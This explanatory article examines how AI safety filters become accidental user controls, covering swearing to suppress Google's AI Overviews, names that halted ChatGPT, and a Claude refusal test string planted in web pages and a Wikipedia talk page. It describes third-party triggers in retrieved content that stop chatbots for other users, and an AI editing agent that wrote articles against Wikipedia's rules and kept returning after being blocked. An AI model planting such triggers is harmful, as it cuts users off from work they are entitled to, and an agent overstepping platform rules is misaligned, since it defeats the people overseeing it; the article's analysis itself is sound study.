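# When safety filters create accidental user controls in deployed AI products

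## How safety filters work and when one becomes a control

A safety filter is a component that developers add to an AI product to catch harmful material. It works alongside a core system, such as a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) or a search engine, which does the product's main job. The filter inspects what users type, what the product reads, or what it is about to show. When the filter finds something unwanted, the product may block the material, hide a feature, end the conversation, add a warning or hand the request to a different model. The word, name, string or topic that sets off a filter is its trigger, and the product's response is the filter action.

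Developers want filters to reduce harm, but anyone who knows what triggers a filter can set it off on purpose to get an effect they want. For instance, people have sworn in Google searches to get rid of the AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the ordinary results. This is an accidental control, a dependable way to change a product's behaviour by triggering a safety filter for a purpose its builders did not have in mind. Whether a given trick counts as one depends a good deal on where the filter sits in the product and how it flags content.

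### One request, followed through

Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The question is sensible, but many of its words also appear in harmful requests.

An input filter runs before the model answers, so it can check only the user's text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly released input filter, says the filter can inform decisions to allow, block, log, route or escalate a request. Routing can send the request to a fallback model, a second and usually weaker model that answers instead. According to Google's *Safety settings* for developers who build on its Gemini models, a blocked request fails with an error code that gives a reason, such as "jailbreak" or "blocklist".

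If the question gets through, it reaches a model with its own learned tendency to decline some requests. Developers train this tendency with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) contrasts this built-in approach with the separate "guard models" that many recent products use to screen inputs and outputs. With the built-in approach, the model processes the whole conversation, and the filter action is the answer it writes. That answer doesn't have to be a flat refusal. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5 describes a move from hard refusals to "safe-completions", a training method that focuses more on whether the answer is safe than on whether the question sounds dangerous.

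The chatbot now searches the web, so the model also reads pages written by someone other than the user. AI Overviews work in a similar way. Google's *AI Overviews* describes a customised language model that is integrated with the search engine's ranking systems and is meant to show only information supported by top web results. A filter can inspect this retrieved text too. Microsoft's Foundry platform for building AI applications offers four inspection points for agents (models that can act through other software): the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. For a plain model, a developer can set a filter to annotate what it finds without blocking it, but the only option for agents is to annotate and block.

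The developer's setup determines whether a filter checks the retrieved text. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent has a violence filter on the user's question and the final answer, but not on tool calls or tool responses. The underlying model has its own violence filter with a different setting, but the agent's configuration completely overrides the model's.

The output filter then inspects the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes one that assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of harm as the model produces it, so the product can cut the answer off partway. This catches harm that an input filter cannot detect, such as when the answer to an innocent question drifts into operational detail. On Google's cloud platform, the filter removes the content of a blocked answer and, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, gives the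 model no feedback.

Newer systems also monitor the model's activations, which are its internal numerical states. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read these activations and can intervene while the model is still answering. OpenAI also blocks some outputs in real time and looks for unsafe patterns across several conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cascade in which a lightweight probe of the model's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage, which evaluates the question and answer together. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computation, but the user may never notice it.

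A product can also have a display rule that hides an answer even when it passes every check. Google says it has refined its systems to try to keep AI Overviews off queries about "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics". In that case, the filter hides the overview but leaves the ordinary search results in place. Summaries can also be missing for reasons other than safety. Search Engine Journal reports that, according to Google's Robby Stein, the system learns where people find summaries useful and leaves them out elsewhere, for example when someone searches for an athlete's name and mostly wants photos and biographical details. A missing AI Overview is therefore weak evidence by itself that a safety filter fired.

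### Word lists, classifiers and learned refusals

The crudest filter is a list of words. *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes one such filter. A developer can switch on a ready-made profanity list, which AWS keeps updating, and add up to 10,000 custom words or phrases of at most three words each. The filter looks for exact matches in prompts, responses or both, and either blocks the text or only reports the match. It ignores context, which makes it easy to evade with a misspelling but also extremely predictable. A listed word will trigger it every time unless someone edits the list.

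A trained classifier, by contrast, learns from labelled examples and gives a score. Google's gives two for each category of harm, one for the probability that the text is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be, and the developer picks the threshold for blocking. In a sample published by Google, a blocked answer has a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content but a severity score of only 0.43. Google also returns separate stop codes for a blocklist term and a suspected breach of safety policy, which helps developers tell the two mechanisms apart, though ordinary users typically have no such help.

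Classifiers can take context into account, which makes their mistakes harder to predict. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer reports that Microsoft's filter blocked a French sentence about asking users whether they prefer formal or informal address, labelling it "Sexual (medium)". In other cases, a classifier behaves much like a word list. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a guard that relies too heavily on keywords will catch many unsafe prompts but also turn away harmless users.

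Learned refusals vary a lot from model to model. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening, presented three of Anthropic's Claude models with biological sequences, some of them toxins and some harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused to engage with a harmless one. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6%. A topic that reliably stops one model may do nothing at all to its sibling. (From outside, it is also often hard to know whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a separate filter in front of it.)

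These sequences and the French sentence are false positives, meaning harmless inputs or outputs that a filter treats as harmful. Developers usually report them as a rate. Anthropic's first classifiers of this type raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, and the newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. These averages can hide large differences between subjects. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general benchmark and 26% of those from an expert-level one.

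A filter's average error rate matters even less for accidental controls, because a person needs only one phrase that reliably triggers the filter. A filter that misfires on one in 2,000 harmless requests could still misfire every time on a particular phrase.

### What turns a trigger into a control

A trigger becomes an accidental control when three conditions hold:

1. The trigger works dependably.
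2. It costs little to use.
3. Someone wants the filter action for a reason unrelated to safety.

None of these conditions has a sharp threshold. A trigger that works nine times in ten is still worth using if the user can retype the request after a failure, but much less so if the user has only one chance. Side effects count as well as effort, so an extra word that removes an unwanted feature but also spoils the search results is a burden even though it is easy to type. The third condition depends on people, so a trigger can be in a product for years and become a control only when somebody finds a use for it.

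A jailbreak gets past a safety filter to obtain material it should stop, whereas an accidental control depends on the filter firing. Progress against jailbreaks is therefore little evidence of progress against accidental controls. Anthropic's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmless phrases would trigger the classifiers on demand. A more sensitive filter may well stop more jailbreaks while also giving users more ways to trigger it. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* studies the reverse of a jailbreak, attacks that make guard models reject harmless requests. Such an attack would count as an accidental control if it were also easy to use and dependable, but it probably wouldn't qualify if each use took skilled preparation.

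Gemini's blocking thresholds are an official setting. Google documents them and intends developers to choose their own. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable filters are off by default. Companies make no commitment to preserve an accidental control, and a routine filter update can remove one without anyone at the company knowing it existed.

Most false positives are just a nuisance. The developer with the French sentence wanted an answer and got an error. That sentence would become a control only if someone began pasting it into conversations to stop the chatbot. Some accidental controls don't involve a false positive at all. When a profanity list catches a swear word, the filter is working as specified, and a user can swear deliberately to trigger it.

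Who holds the control also matters. Sometimes it is the user, who types the trigger and lives with the result. But if a product reads web pages, emails or documents, these can contain a trigger that a third party put there, and that third party then decides what the user gets. The user may not know why the product stopped, or want it to stop. Third parties could trigger filters on other people in this way before chatbots existed.

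### Two cases from outside AI

The following two filters are useful tests of the definition because both involve an automatic detector that people tried to set off. Neither protects an AI product, though, and calling a copyright filter a "safety" filter is a stretch.

The first example is the colour photocopier that will not copy banknotes. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) recounts that manufacturers added a feature that stops the copier from printing a banknote when it detects a certain pattern of small circles. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) had described the pattern as five circles, each 1 mm across and usually yellow, in a fixed arrangement that a machine can find easily in the blue part of the image. The copier is therefore detecting the circles, not really recognising money. *Software Detection of Currency* (2004) calls the pattern "both necessary and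 sufficient" to stop the photocopier tested, and a mailing-list post, *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, reports that the five circles on an otherwise blank sheet were enough to set off the machine in that experiment.

So a page's designer could, in principle, prevent copying by adding five dots. Eden (2024), in *You can't photocopy this blogpost (abusing EURion in CSS)*, tried this half in jest, placing the pattern behind a blog post and inviting readers to print and copy it. One reader did both on an Epson machine without any problem, and guessed that the circles might have to be the same size as on a real note. Another pasted a screenshot into Photoshop Elements and got no warning, although the same program had flagged photos of real banknotes earlier that week.

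Imaging software uses a different detector from copiers, which makes the second result less surprising. *Software Detection of Currency* found that an image of part of a £10 note opened normally, even though it contained all the known circle patterns. With one extra column of pixels, the same image was detected as currency, even after the tester had blanked out the circles. The five circles meet the first two conditions on the right copier, and anyone who wants to keep a document from being copied supplies the third, but the circles don't meet the first condition across copiers in general. Whether a trigger is dependable depends on the particular machine, so a trigger may not stay dependable in an AI product that changes every few weeks.

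In the second case, a sheriff's sergeant in Alameda County, California, began playing a Taylor Swift song on a phone in 2021 while activists were filming. Common Dreams (2021) quotes the sergeant's explanation: "I'm playing my music so that you can't post on YouTube." The sergeant was trying to trigger Content ID, YouTube's copyright filter. Lamstein (2024), in *Swifties or Swift Suppression?*, explains that the filter compares uploaded videos with a database of works submitted by rightsholders. When it finds a match, the rightsholder can have the video blocked, take the advertising revenue or just track the video. The filter cannot distinguish a song in the background of a police encounter from a pirated music video.

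The trick took almost no effort, and the motive had nothing to do with protecting musicians. If it works, anyone can use it. According to Reason magazine, the writer Cory Doctorow rejected a proposal in 2019 to play copyrighted songs at neo-Nazi rallies to keep footage offline, because police officers could do the same at protests. The Alameda County sheriff's office later changed its policy to forbid the practice, according to Lamstein.

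The tactic is unreliable. The activists' video stayed on YouTube, and Reason found that the other police videos it discussed were also still online. Plagiarism Today's *Can You Weaponize Copyright to Prevent Livestreaming?* concludes that the tactic could work in theory but usually does not, because the filter has to detect the song and the response then depends on what the copyright holder wants and what the platform can do.

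The digital-rights group EFF reasonably replies that famous cases are a bad sample. No platform or record label wants to take down a video that the press is writing about, and a video that the filter blocks at upload never becomes famous. That is a reason to doubt that the known failures show how often the tactic works, but the actual success rate remains unknown. Officers plainly wanted the videos removed, and playing music took almost no effort. Without a count of how often the music keeps a video offline, though, it remains an attempted control rather than an established one.

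## Case reports: swearing to remove Google's AI summaries

The evidence that adding a swear word to a Google search removes the AI summary is a good deal better than the evidence that officers can keep protest videos offline by playing pop music. An officer may never find out whether the music worked, while someone searching sees the result immediately and anyone else can repeat the search, as several news outlets did in early 2025.

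AI Overviews had been part of Google's results for less than a year at that point. Thomson, Nagappa and Weinbrand (2025), in *AI overviews have transformed Google search*, illustrate the change with a popular question in Australia, how to inspect a used car. At the beginning of 2024, Google answered it with a list of individual results. By the end of the year, the experience was "completely different".

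### The tests of January 2025

The advice was to put a swear word somewhere in a Google search to make the AI Overview disappear. By 31 January, it had been going round social media for about a week. Nobody seems to know who discovered the trick. *The Weird, Yet Useful Trick That Seems To Turn Off Google AI* (2025) reports that it had been circulating on Tumblr, and that SlashGear, which published the article, heard of it from Nino Cipri, a user of the social network Bluesky.

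Government Technology's *Does the 'curse to disable Google AI' trick really work?* describes the most informative test, in which the technology site Ars Technica inserted different adjectives into a single question about how to turn off Google's AI results. The AI Overview never appeared with a swear word and always appeared with a milder adjective such as "lousy". Adding any word changes a search and might by itself have removed the summary, but the results with milder adjectives make that unlikely.

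Other outlets tested their own questions. Gizmodo's *Add F\*cking to Your Google Searches to Neutralize AI Summaries* (2025) describes a search for the size of Yale's student body, which produced a large AI Overview when phrased politely and a plain list of links when phrased rudely. SlashGear got the same result when it asked how to stop a dog from snoring. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI overviews can be bypassed with this simple trick* reports success with two questions, one about removing AI Overviews and one about Tom's Guide itself. Android Authority's *Want to turn off AI Overviews?* (2025) reports that swearing turned the summaries off "like a switch" in its tests.

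These were quick checks by journalists, and the accounts don't give the number of times anyone ran each search. That is a real gap, because the summaries "often don't trigger" anyway, according to Google's *AI features and your website*. Suppose a polite question brings up a summary 80% of the time. A single rude version without one would then be a coincidence one time in five, and Gizmodo's Yale search proves little by itself. Five rude searches in a row without a summary would be a coincidence about once in 3,000 tries, if the searches are independent. The outlets ran at least that many between them. (The 80% is only for illustration, and a site has more reason to publish a trick that works than one that fails.)

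So the trick probably worked reliably that week, at least for the kinds of questions journalists tried. A paired test, which runs the same search many times with and without the suspected trigger, would measure its success rate.

### What might make the summary disappear

The outlets quote no explanation from Google, and Android Authority says the cause is hard to be sure of without one. Google's published rules help narrow the possibilities, but they don't specifically mention swearing in searches.

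One possibility is a filter on the query, which detects the swear word and stops the summary from appearing. Android Authority and Tom's Guide both lean towards this explanation. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives it some support. It says that Google's search systems have become better over the years at detecting when someone may be at risk of self-harm or is looking for explicit content. AI Mode, a version of search that works more like a chatbot, relies on these systems and aims to show links instead of an AI answer where that seems appropriate.

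Google therefore already had a way to classify searches before any model wrote an answer. It describes this for AI Mode, but it also tries to keep AI Overviews off explicit topics, and could plausibly use the same detectors for both. A search for the number of students at Yale isn't explicit, but many swear words are also sexual terms, so adding one might well cause a detector to classify the search as a request for pornography. In that case, the summary disappears because of a false positive, which is useful to anyone who dislikes summaries.

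Another possibility is a filter on the generated answer. Google bars gratuitous profanity, and profanity meant mainly to shock, from many of its search features. That rule dates from May 2023, before AI Overviews launched, and doesn't apply to ordinary web results. Google says AI Overviews follow its overall content policies for search and some of its policies for particular features. A filter based on this rule would fit what people saw, since the summary disappeared and the links stayed.

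A filter that checks only the finished answer does not explain Ars's results well. The rule covers what Google displays, and a summary of Yale's enrolment has no reason to contain a swear word. The model might repeat the user's wording, and Gizmodo guesses that Google trained Gemini, the model behind the summaries, to avoid repeating expletives. But a model would probably repeat a swear word only some of the time, whereas Ars lost the summary every time it swore.

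A filter could also act on the pages the model summarizes. Google bases its summaries on top web results and uses SafeSearch, its filter for explicit results, to help keep explicit or shocking material out of the summaries. Adding a swear word to a search may bring up pages that contain it, and Google might then reject those pages as sources. If this is the cause, the trick should fail whenever the swear word leaves the top results unchanged. The outlets didn't report testing this.

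Alternatively, no safety filter may be involved, and Google's system may drop the summary because it has learned from users' behaviour that the summary adds little. PPC Land's *Google's Liz Reid on who will own search* (2026) reports that "What is a Corgi?" brought up an AI Overview when "Corgi" alone did not, and that Reid, Google's head of search, attributed the difference to this kind of learning rather than to the question mark.

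Perhaps people who swear in searches also tend to skip summaries, and the system has learned this. Or perhaps the wording is so unusual that good sources are scarce. Google calls such searches "data voids" and says it has tried to limit AI Overviews on them. Ars's mild adjectives count against the second explanation, because a search with "lousy" in it is also unusual but kept its summary. They don't rule out the first, because a system that learns from behaviour could have learned different things about mild and strong language. If either explanation is right, swearing is still a useful trick, but it isn't an accidental control in the sense used here, because it doesn't trigger a safety filter.

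When SlashGear searched for "What is SlashGear", Google showed a featured snippet, a passage extracted from a web page and placed above the ordinary results. Adding a swear word to the end of the query made the snippet disappear too. SlashGear counts snippets among Google's AI features, but extracting a passage from a web page doesn't depend on whether Gemini will generate profanity. Something that affects both features, such as a check on the query or a shared policy on profanity, would explain the result better. However, this was one search, and the added word may have changed the ranking enough to remove the snippet by itself.

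A filter on the query seems the most likely cause, but there is little evidence. Outside researchers have found AI Overviews hidden in the code of results pages, so Google's systems may have written summaries in these cases without displaying them.

### One guess, many articles

Most of the coverage offered some version of the theory that the AI doesn't respond to searches containing swear words because Google doesn't want it to swear. Ars presented this as speculation, Android Authority called it "the prevailing theory", Gizmodo offered a similar guess, and Tom's Guide used the word "allegedly". The searches run by the last three are separate evidence that the trick worked, but because all three articles mention Ars, their agreement about the cause adds little support for the theory.

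Researchers who study how people make sense of hidden algorithms call explanations like this folk theories. A folk theory can be wrong and still lead to good advice. Someone who wants plain links only needs to know that swearing removes the summary, and can confirm it with a single search. This is probably much of the reason the trick spread so fast. It also needs no software or technical knowledge, and it is funny. Gizmodo found it more cathartic than the older trick of editing the search page's address, and Tom's Guide said that swearing at the AI "feels pretty good".

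A wrong theory does more harm when people use it to make predictions. SlashGear suggested that readers try swearing at ChatGPT, and said the chatbot would usually refuse to respond and show a warning about its usage policies. The article reports no test of this, and how a search engine treats a swear word is weak evidence about another company's chatbot.

Gizmodo expected Google to close the loophole eventually. That would be easy if the cause were an isolated quirk, but if a filter for explicit searches removes the summaries, Google would have to make that filter more tolerant or more precise. It might reasonably decide that restoring a few missing summaries is not worth the risk.

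### What the extra word costs

A search engine treats a swear word as part of the search, so adding one may change the links as well as remove the summary. Android Authority warned readers to expect some spicier results and suggested varying the swear words. Government Technology repeated a similar warning from Ars, particularly for people with SafeSearch off. When Tom's Guide added a swear word, the results led straight to a Reddit thread, which the site noted is not always helpful. SlashGear preferred its new results because its own homepage moved to the top.

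How much a user loses by swearing therefore depends on the search. Someone looking up a university's enrolment will probably find it anyway, but someone researching a medical symptom or looking for classroom material has more to lose, and has alternatives that don't involve swearing.

Google's own alternative is the Web filter, a tab that limits the page to text links. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, the user selects it after running a search. This takes an extra click each time and removes other features the user may have wanted. Tom's Guide describes a short code that produces a similar page when added to the search URL, and a website that adds the code automatically.

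Many people instead type "-ai" at the end of a search. The minus sign normally tells Google to leave out pages containing the word that follows, so this too can change the links. Tom's Guide says a minus sign works with other words as well, which suggests that the operator matters more than the word "ai". Slaw's *Tips Tuesday* (2025), a column for legal professionals on a Canadian website, pointed out in late February that "-ai" won't work for a search that is itself about AI. For those searches, the column recommended either profanity or the Web tab, which is Google's official method.

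### Why people wanted an off switch

Google describes AI Overviews as a core part of search, like the panels of facts that appear beside some results, and tells users that they cannot turn such features off. Users can switch off "AI in Search" in Google's testing area, Labs, but that setting is for experimental features. (The same help page warns that Google is changing its search settings, so some of these details may soon be out of date.)

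Inaccuracy was a large part of the complaint. Soon after launch, AI Overviews became notorious for advising people to put glue on pizza and to eat pebbles. Gizmodo argued that a summary at the top of the page looks authoritative, which makes misinformation worse. It also suggested that people who keep finding ways to remove the summaries may never have wanted them.

Google, however, said in March 2025 that people who use AI Overviews search more and are more satisfied with their results. *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Reid as saying in November 2026 that people "want AI and the web" and not AI alone. By June 2026 the summaries had more than 2.5 billion monthly users.

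We can't tell from either side's evidence how many people would use an off switch. A feature that is on by default and can't be turned off will have many users whether or not they like it. The popularity of the swearing trick shows that some people were annoyed enough to try it, but they could be a small minority. Google could estimate the number by offering the switch to a random sample of users and counting how many turn the summaries off and leave them off.

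Publishers want to opt out of the summaries for other reasons. Ahrefs research from February 2026, cited by PPC Land, found that the top-ranking pages get 58% fewer clicks when an AI Overview is present. Google was then describing a publisher opt-out as a huge engineering challenge, and in June it was still building one, according to PPC Land's *Liz Reid says paywalls kill traffic and AI Mode favors niche publishers* (2026). Such an opt-out lets a website keep its material out of the summaries but does not let people search without seeing them.

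The argument reached schools in November 2026. Tangermann's opinion piece *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (2026) draws on a New York Times report that Google was pressing schools not to ban its AI by threatening to cut off their access to its search engine. Senator Bernie Sanders called this extortion. Google replied that it was giving schools "more choice, not less", and that AI Overviews and AI Mode in schools would lead students through problems step by step instead of giving quick answers. Schools had asked for search without AI, which this doesn't provide, though it may well be better for learning. Tangermann concludes that Google appears to have removed the AI-free option.

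Swearing is a poor substitute for an official setting in a classroom because pupils aren't supposed to swear. Each pupil would also have to type the swear word, whereas a school needs a setting that an administrator can apply to every search.

### When "ignore" broke the summary

In May 2026 people found other words that disrupted AI Overviews, in what looks at first glance like the same phenomenon. A user on X noticed that searching for "disregard" no longer brought up a definition. Instead, the summary read like a chatbot's reply to an order, with a promise to ignore the previous prompt and start afresh. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reports similar trouble with "ignore", "forget", "remember", "start" and "finished". Adding the word "definition" to the search didn't seem to help.

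Reid explained on a podcast the following month that Google had been extending its definitions to many more words and languages, and that for some of those words the system "thought it was a command instead of a definition". A language model receives both its instructions and the user's search as text, so it can easily mistake a search that is just an imperative verb for an instruction.

Swearing in a search removes the summary and leaves the links, probably because a filter blocks the summary. The "ignore" failure was a fault in the core system rather than an accidental control. The summary still appeared but was useless, and there is no sign that a filter was involved. The failure also had no obvious use, since a person who looks up a word wants to know what it means.

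The fault was erratic too. In Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* (2026), the reporter couldn't reproduce it on a desktop computer. On the reporter's phone, "disregard" broke the summary but "ignore" and "dismiss" did not. A colleague saw the fault on a work account but not on a personal one, and the site's US editor-in-chief got odd replies to "cancel" and "stop" in AI Mode. If Google's summaries can behave differently on one person's two accounts, the journalists' handful of swearing tests may not represent what everyone else would have seen.

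Google treated the fault as a bug from the start. It told reporters on 22 May that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that a fix was coming, and Reid later said the team had found and fixed the cause. The contrast with swearing is understandable, because people who wanted a definition complained when they got nonsense, while people who swore to remove a summary were pleased when it disappeared and had little reason to report a fault.

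It is unclear whether swearing still works in December 2026. The tests are almost two years old, and Google has changed its search engine a great deal since. Reid said in April 2026 that as models improve, Google can show summaries for more searches without lowering their quality. Better models may already have ended the swearing trick if it depended on a judgement that rude searches make poor material for a summary, but if it depends on a filter for explicit searches, it could outlast several generations of models. Anyone could start to check whether the trick still works in a few minutes by repeating Ars's comparison with the same mild and strong adjectives.

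## Case reports: names and test strings that stop a chatbot

People who swear in a Google search to remove the AI summary still get the links. Filters in two chatbots were more disruptive because they ended whole conversations and could be triggered by text the user had not written. ChatGPT stopped when certain people's names came up, and Anthropic's Claude stopped when it read a test string that the company had published to help developers.

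### Six names that ended the chat

Around the end of November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not answer the question "Who is David Mayer?" The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that the chatbot began to answer, stopped partway and erased what it had written, leaving the message "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the name had this effect anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, and that the chat then ended. According to Entrepreneur, the user could only regenerate the answer, which produced the same error.

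Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five more such names that people soon found: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, two American law professors; David Faber, a television news anchor; and Guido Scorza, an Italian expert on data protection.

The error message gave no reason, so people guessed. Many on Reddit decided that the name belonged to David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family. The Wall Street Journal thought this unlikely because ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild". That is weak evidence, since a filter matching the exact words "David Mayer" would allow "David de Rothschild" whoever it was meant to protect. Rothschild's statement to the Guardian that no such request had been made is stronger evidence.

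### Evidence that the block sat outside the model

These errors didn't look like a model's own refusals, whose wording usually varies. A language model can only add to what it has written, so other software must have deleted the half-finished answers. Willison (2024), in *3rd December 2024*, adds that the names caused problems only in the consumer ChatGPT apps, not in OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models.

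Users' experiments also suggest that the filter was checking ChatGPT's answers for the plain name. *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, reports that ChatGPT understood the name in base64, a code that rewrites text as a different series of characters. 404 Media's article describes people getting the error when they gave ChatGPT the name spelled backwards and asked it to read the letters from right to left. The reversed prompt didn't contain the plain name, but it asked ChatGPT to write it. ChatGPT could presumably discuss the base64 version without spelling out the name.

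The filter also matched names strictly. Sewell (2024), in *Solved*, says that a first name, a space and a surname triggered it, but that a name with a middle initial got through. The output filter was therefore probably a hard-coded list of names, and any exact match stopped the answer. It may also have checked prompts, which would explain why a name anywhere in a prompt was enough to stop the answer, but ChatGPT's tendency to repeat a user's words would explain this too.

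When asked for the reason, ChatGPT replied, "I'm not sure what happened there!", according to a New York Times report that also ran in Deccan Herald as *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* A model has no information about a separate filter unless someone puts it in the training data or the prompt, so any explanation it gives is a guess.

### How the names got onto the list

ChatGPT's trouble with certain names probably started with Hood. Fortune (2023) reports that ChatGPT had named Hood among the people found guilty in a bribery case at a banknote printer owned by Australia's central bank. Hood had worked there and reported the bribes, according to Hood's lawyers, and never faced charges. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in the spring of 2023, and about a month later a Techdirt reader pointed out that ChatGPT failed on the name. The two sides settled out of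 court, according to Willison.

Benj Edwards, who covered the names for Ars Technica, dates the filter to April 2023, after that settlement. Techdirt called his account speculation, and Edwards replied in the comments that OpenAI knew of the reporting and had not disputed it. OpenAI says it doesn't comment on individual cases, so its silence is weak evidence for his account, but the timing makes a link with Hood's complaint likely.

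Turley's case looks similar. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against Turley and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that the name had by then produced errors for more than a year and that OpenAI never got in touch. Turley did not sue, so Sewell is wrong to say that the people on the list had tried to sue OpenAI. Scorza had posted about using European privacy law to get personal data deleted. Zittrain never asked for a block and doesn't know the reason for it, and nobody seems to know how Faber's name got there. Defamation complaints therefore account for perhaps two of the six names.

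OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said of the name David Mayer that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". If so, at least one name reached the list through a tool and not because a lawyer asked for it. OpenAI would not say whether the mistake was related to the theatre historian David Mayer, who died in 2023 after years of trouble because a Chechen rebel had used the same name as an alias.

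Sewell defends the rule as faster and cheaper than retraining a model over a handful of names. Techdirt accepts that it may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but doubts that it can scale. Both seem right. The rule stopped ChatGPT from repeating a false story about Hood, but it also blocked every true story about him and anything about other people named Brian Hood. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a user who changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer and found that the chatbot would not acknowledge it.

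### Which names are still blocked

OpenAI fixed the "David Mayer" error within days. The New York Times report published in Deccan Herald on 7 December 2024 found that the names of Hood, Turley, Zittrain and Faber still caused errors.

In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked ChatGPT several times who Jonathan Turley was and got the same error each time. The group took this as political censorship, partly because ChatGPT would discuss Nina Jankowicz, an opponent of Turley's on free speech. The other blocked names make that explanation unlikely, and Turley sees no reason to suspect a corporate conspiracy. The group's test does show that the block on Turley's name outlasted the one on Mayer's by at least four months. There seems to be no published check from 2026, so nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence which names are still blocked.

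### When someone else supplies the name

The filter was only a nuisance to people who typed a blocked name themselves, but it could become an accidental control if someone used the name to stop a chatbot that another person was using.

Researchers showed that a blocked name in an image can stop a chatbot. TechRound describes such names as embedded in pictures as hard-to-read text. Someone who uploads one of these pictures can lose the session without noticing the name or understanding what went wrong.

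Another suggestion was that a website could keep ChatGPT away by including a blocked name in its text. This is plausible, but less certain to work than typing the name into a chat. If the filter checked only ChatGPT's answers, it would block an answer that repeated the name but not one that summarised another part of the page. There seem to be no reports of a site owner doing this successfully. The name filter was dependable and easy to trigger, but there is little evidence that anyone put it to practical use.

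### A test string for developers

The evidence of practical use is much better for Claude. Many apps stream a model's answer, displaying it as the model writes it, so a filter can interrupt when part of the answer is already on the screen. Since the Claude 4 models, the app has received a stop code when this happens, but Anthropic's documentation warned developers that the code came without a message for the user. Their software had to recognise the code, handle the unfinished answer and show the user a suitable message.

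This is awkward to test, because the filter normally fires only on material that breaks Anthropic's rules. The documentation therefore supplied a harmless string that triggered the same response. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, calls it "a great QA tool", since developers could reliably check their handling without writing a prompt that violated policy. Antivirus scanners are similarly designed to flag a harmless file called EICAR, so that people can confirm the scanner is running.

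Anthropic told developers to send the string as their prompt, but Claude also stopped when the string was in a web page or file that someone else had written. The security researcher morattisec reported that Claude apparently stopped too when given a link to the string's documentation page and asked what it was.

### Why one occurrence blocked everything after it

Chat software normally resends the whole conversation to the model with each new message. Suppose a user has spent an afternoon editing a report with Claude, then asks it to look at a web page that contains the string, and Claude stops. The user gives up on the page and asks for help with the next paragraph of the report, but the software sends the page's text along with the new request, so the filter fires again. It will keep firing, however harmless the later messages are, until someone removes that text or starts a new conversation.

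According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer must remove or change the refused turn after a refusal, because continuing without doing so leads to more refusals. Software that does this automatically might lose one exchange, but software that replays its stored history unchanged can stay broken until a person steps in. In a shared chat, one participant's message becomes part of everyone's history, so it can cause refusals for the other participants too.

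Frichette describes this as a risk in how developers connect Claude to untrusted text, not as a vulnerability in Claude itself. That is rather lenient on Anthropic, since its own chat app also stopped.

Ordinary filter flags can persist in the same way. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was rejecting security researchers' simple follow-up messages because of something earlier in the conversation. The researchers had to start new sessions. No test string was involved, so removing one could not have solved the problem.

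### Keeping Claude off a website

The blogger Aphyr was getting a lot of spam written by language models and put the string on every page of the site. When Aphyr asked Claude about a page on the blog, the app showed "Chat paused" and a notice that the model's safety filters had flagged the chat. Other site owners also added the string to their pages. A page by cerement (2026), in *of agents and refusals*, carried it in February, a couple of days after word of it had spread.

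Aphyr found two limits. Claude would often say that it was downloading a page when it was really reading a stored copy shared with other users, so a newly added string had no effect until the copy was replaced. Aphyr expected that to take a few days. (A site owner who changed their mind would presumably face the same delay in the other direction.)

The string also seemed to stop Claude only when it was formatted as computer code. Claude seemed to ignore it in the page's header and in ordinary paragraphs. Another site owner commented that the string hadn't worked on their sites, where they had not used code formatting. Aphyr doesn't offer an explanation. Perhaps the software that converts web pages into plain text for Claude alters some characters in ordinary paragraphs but leaves code unchanged.

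The trigger was fairly dependable once a site owner had worked out how to place it, and it cost almost nothing. It is unclear whether it reduced spam. Aphyr's post reports that the string stopped Claude but does not report a fall in spam, and a spammer could switch to another company's model.

### The string on a Wikipedia talk page

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors used the string against an AI agent built on Claude. The agent had been editing under the name TomWikiAssist and had written several new articles, which Wikipedia's rules did not allow. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an editor posted the string on the agent's talk page and the agent stopped responding. Another editor then blocked the account. Some days later the agent was answering questions on the talk page again, and when an editor tried the string a second time, it had no effect.

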